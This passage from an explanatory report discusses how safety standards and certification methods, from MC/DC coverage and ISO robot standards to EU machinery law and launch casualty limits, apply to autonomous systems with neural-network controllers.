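Tests 1 and 2 differ only in distance, so they show that distance matters. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for speed, and tests 3 and 4 for the crew's command. Four tests are enough, whereas covering every combination would take eight. A program with thousands of decisions still needs many tests, and NIST cites a NASA study's estimate that MC/DC typically takes 85% to 90% or more of a software budget.

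A neural network can meet the same criterion with very little testing. Its code typically repeats one decision, whether a weighted sum is above zero, thousands of times, so a single run will probably cover both outcomes. The code also stays the same whatever the network has learned, so covering it provides almost no evidence that the network behaves correctly.

Trained control networks are difficult to certify because engineers can't infer much from a network's response to one input about its response to the next. *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, a trade-press article in Vertical, instead attributes the difficulty to nondeterminism, as people often do. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that a trained control network is typically fixed and gives the same output whenever it gets the same input.

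The inconsistent car autopilots that Li and colleagues tested had a version of this problem. Coverage measures rely on the assumption that a car that completes a manoeuvre from one position would also complete it if started from any point along the way. This was false for most of the autopilots, so a passed test covered less than testers would normally assume. Li and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are currently impossible for such autopilots.

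Aviation bodies are writing rules for machine learning. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. The standard focuses on models that finish learning before they enter service, and extends the usual chain of evidence to the training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024 and proposed formal specifications in November 2025. The 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them. It leaves for later the more independent kind of automation that a lander needs when it has to act before anyone on Earth can reply.

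Another approach is to certify a runtime monitor instead of the network. Under ASTM F3269, the runtime assurance standard, the strict requirements apply to the monitor, which is conventional code and so is suited to MC/DC.

The FAA also recommends approving automated tasks one at a time instead of approving an "autonomous aircraft". The advice applies to spacecraft too. "Hold position 10 metres from the station" is a task with limits that an engineer can test, whereas "dock autonomously" combines several tasks, each with its own hazards.

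### Robots around people

Industrial robots have the most settled standards. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people and made the requirements for safety functions more detailed. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, such as machines that carry people or help them walk. ISO standards are voluntary, but European law can treat a product that follows a recognised standard as meeting the legal requirements.

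Balancing robots don't fit the usual rules well, because the standard response to danger is to stop the motors, and a humanoid without power falls over. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall tips over like a uniform rod, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres per second (√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7)). ISO has started work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until it is published, makers have to justify their own choice of safe state, such as crouching before the power goes off.

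Safety functions such as an emergency stop have numerical targets. ISO 13849 grades them by performance level, which limits the rate of dangerous failures, meaning those that leave the function unable to protect anyone. The last column applies the 3/N rule to the upper end of each range:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
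| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |

Many safety functions on industrial robots have to reach level d, and one robot would take 342 years to run for 3 million hours. Manufacturers instead calculate the failure rate from component data, the amount of redundancy and the share of faults that the system detects itself. They also have to take measures against design and software errors, but the calculation doesn't include a failure rate for these errors.

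The calculation covers relays and sensors that break, but not a camera system that misses a person while every component is working. Suppose a trained detector misses one person in 10,000, and 20 people an hour walk into the robot's area. It will miss someone about 0.002 times an hour, 2,000 times the upper limit for level d, even if the electronics qualify for level e.

Two standards from the car industry deal with this gap. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and try to shrink the set of unsafe ones, both known and unknown. UL 4600 covers autonomous products more generally and requires a safety case and an independent assessment. Neither standard sets one failure rate for all systems, so the developer has to propose a target and defend it.

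### The European Union's machinery and AI laws

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers will still assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must take part when a safety function uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The detector in the last example would need outside assessment if it kept learning in the factory. It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that stopped learning before sale.

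The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function, so that a person can remotely receive information from the machine and stop it. This is sensible in a warehouse, but the safety calculation still has to include the supervisor's reaction time.

The AI Act would have placed a second set of duties on many of the same robots, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, took machinery out of the Act's direct application. The European Commission is to add the necessary AI requirements to the machinery rules instead, so a robot maker should eventually have one set of technical requirements to meet. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's short passages on machine learning will be the main rules for AI in these robots. The amendment also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment,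 now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

### Which targets simulation can support

The numbers in these rules measure different things, so a smaller one is not necessarily stricter. Some concern expected casualties, while others concern equipment failures, such as a failed relay. They also cover different lengths of time, since a launch lasts minutes and a robot may run for 50,000 hours.

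| Rule | Numerical target | Could simulation support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Part 450, whole public | 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per launch | Yes, if the accident probabilities have independent support |
| Part 450, one person | 10⁻⁶ chance of casualty per launch | Yes, on the same condition |
| Part 450, highly reliable abort system | 0.999 at 95% confidence | For the decision logic; the hardware needs tests |
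| ISO 13849, level d | Under 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour | Only in part; component data are the main evidence |
| ISO 13849, level e | Under 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour | Only in part |
| Airliner, catastrophic failure | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Not alone |
| NASA classes A to D | None | Only for requirements that the project sets |
| ISO 21448 and UL 4600 | None common to all products | Depends on the target that the developer defends |

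Simulation suits the casualty limits because engineers can start every run with the rocket already failing instead of waiting for a one in 10,000 event. They work out where the debris lands and how many casualties to expect, then multiply by the probability of that failure. The probability is the weak point, because a new rocket has too few flights to show whether it veers off course 2% or 4% of the time. In the earlier example, going from 2% to 4% doubles E_C to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and puts the launch over the limit, however good the debris model is.

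A team could easily run 3,000 simulated flights of the abort system, or many more, to look for errors in the decision logic, but those simulations would not reveal a battery that fails in the cold.

Direct simulation could also test some of the hourly targets, given enough computing power. A thousand computers, each simulating a robot at ten times real speed, would complete 3 million hours in under two weeks. The same computers would need 34 years to complete the 3 billion hours required for an airliner's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Importance sampling could shorten both runs, but it would not remove errors in the disturbance model. Airliner manufacturers calculate that they meet 10⁻⁹ by combining the separate failure rates of redundant equipment, and the result depends on showing that the equipment has no shared cause of failure.

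### Fixed rules or goals

A prescriptive rule specifies what engineers must do, such as achieve MC/DC, while a goal-based rule specifies a result, such as a limit of 10⁻⁴ expected casualties, and engineers choose how to meet it.

Fixed rules are easier to check and harder to argue away. An inspector can see whether a team moved the solar panels with the final flight software, and a manager under pressure can't substitute an explanation for the test. Fixed rules also help small companies that have no specialists in risk analysis. But they preserve the assumptions of the technology they were written for. MC/DC was a good measure of how thoroughly handwritten logic had been tested, but passing it doesn't show that a neural network has been tested thoroughly.

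Goals can accommodate new designs, and they keep attention on the harm that matters. But someone has to decide whether an unfamiliar argument is good enough, and Part 450 shows how hard that is. In the *Recommendation Report* (2026) of the Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, which the FAA set up to improve the rules, applicants reported months or years of discussion before the formal 180-day review could begin. The FAA's guidance is officially one way to comply, but in practice it often worked like a fixed rule because any other method took so long to justify. At the time of writing, only one operator had moved an existing licence to the new system, though the FAA listed five companies that had done so by the March deadline.

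Most of this evidence comes from companies that want faster licences, and it concerns cost and delay. It doesn't show that the extra analysis was useless for safety. The FAA replies that the parts of an application depend on each other, so a part approved early may need approval again later. This is a fair point, since the reliability of an abort system, for instance, is a direct input to the casualty calculation.

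Besides goals, the committee wanted more published examples of acceptable methods, and it asked the FAA to release its internal checklists for deciding when an application is complete. Its members seem to want a fixed standard of success with a free choice of method, which is reasonable.

They also argue, partly because hazard analysis has no numerical threshold, that the casualty calculation should be the core measure for approval, with hazard analysis as a tool that feeds it. This argument is weaker, because a casualty calculation includes only the failures somebody has listed. If a poor hazard analysis leaves one out, E_C goes down and the rocket looks safer.

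NASA's directive for robotic missions already mixes the two approaches. It states an objective for each area and names a standard that NASA accepts, but a project may propose another method if the agency's technical authorities agree. For autonomous systems, this mixture seems better than either approach alone. Some checks should be compulsory because they take little effort and catch faults that no probability estimate would include, such as running the final software on the real hardware or having a second team derive the signs of the axes. For the learned controller itself, nobody yet knows a fixed procedure that would guarantee safety, so the developer has to argue that it is safe and someone independent has to look for flaws in the argument.
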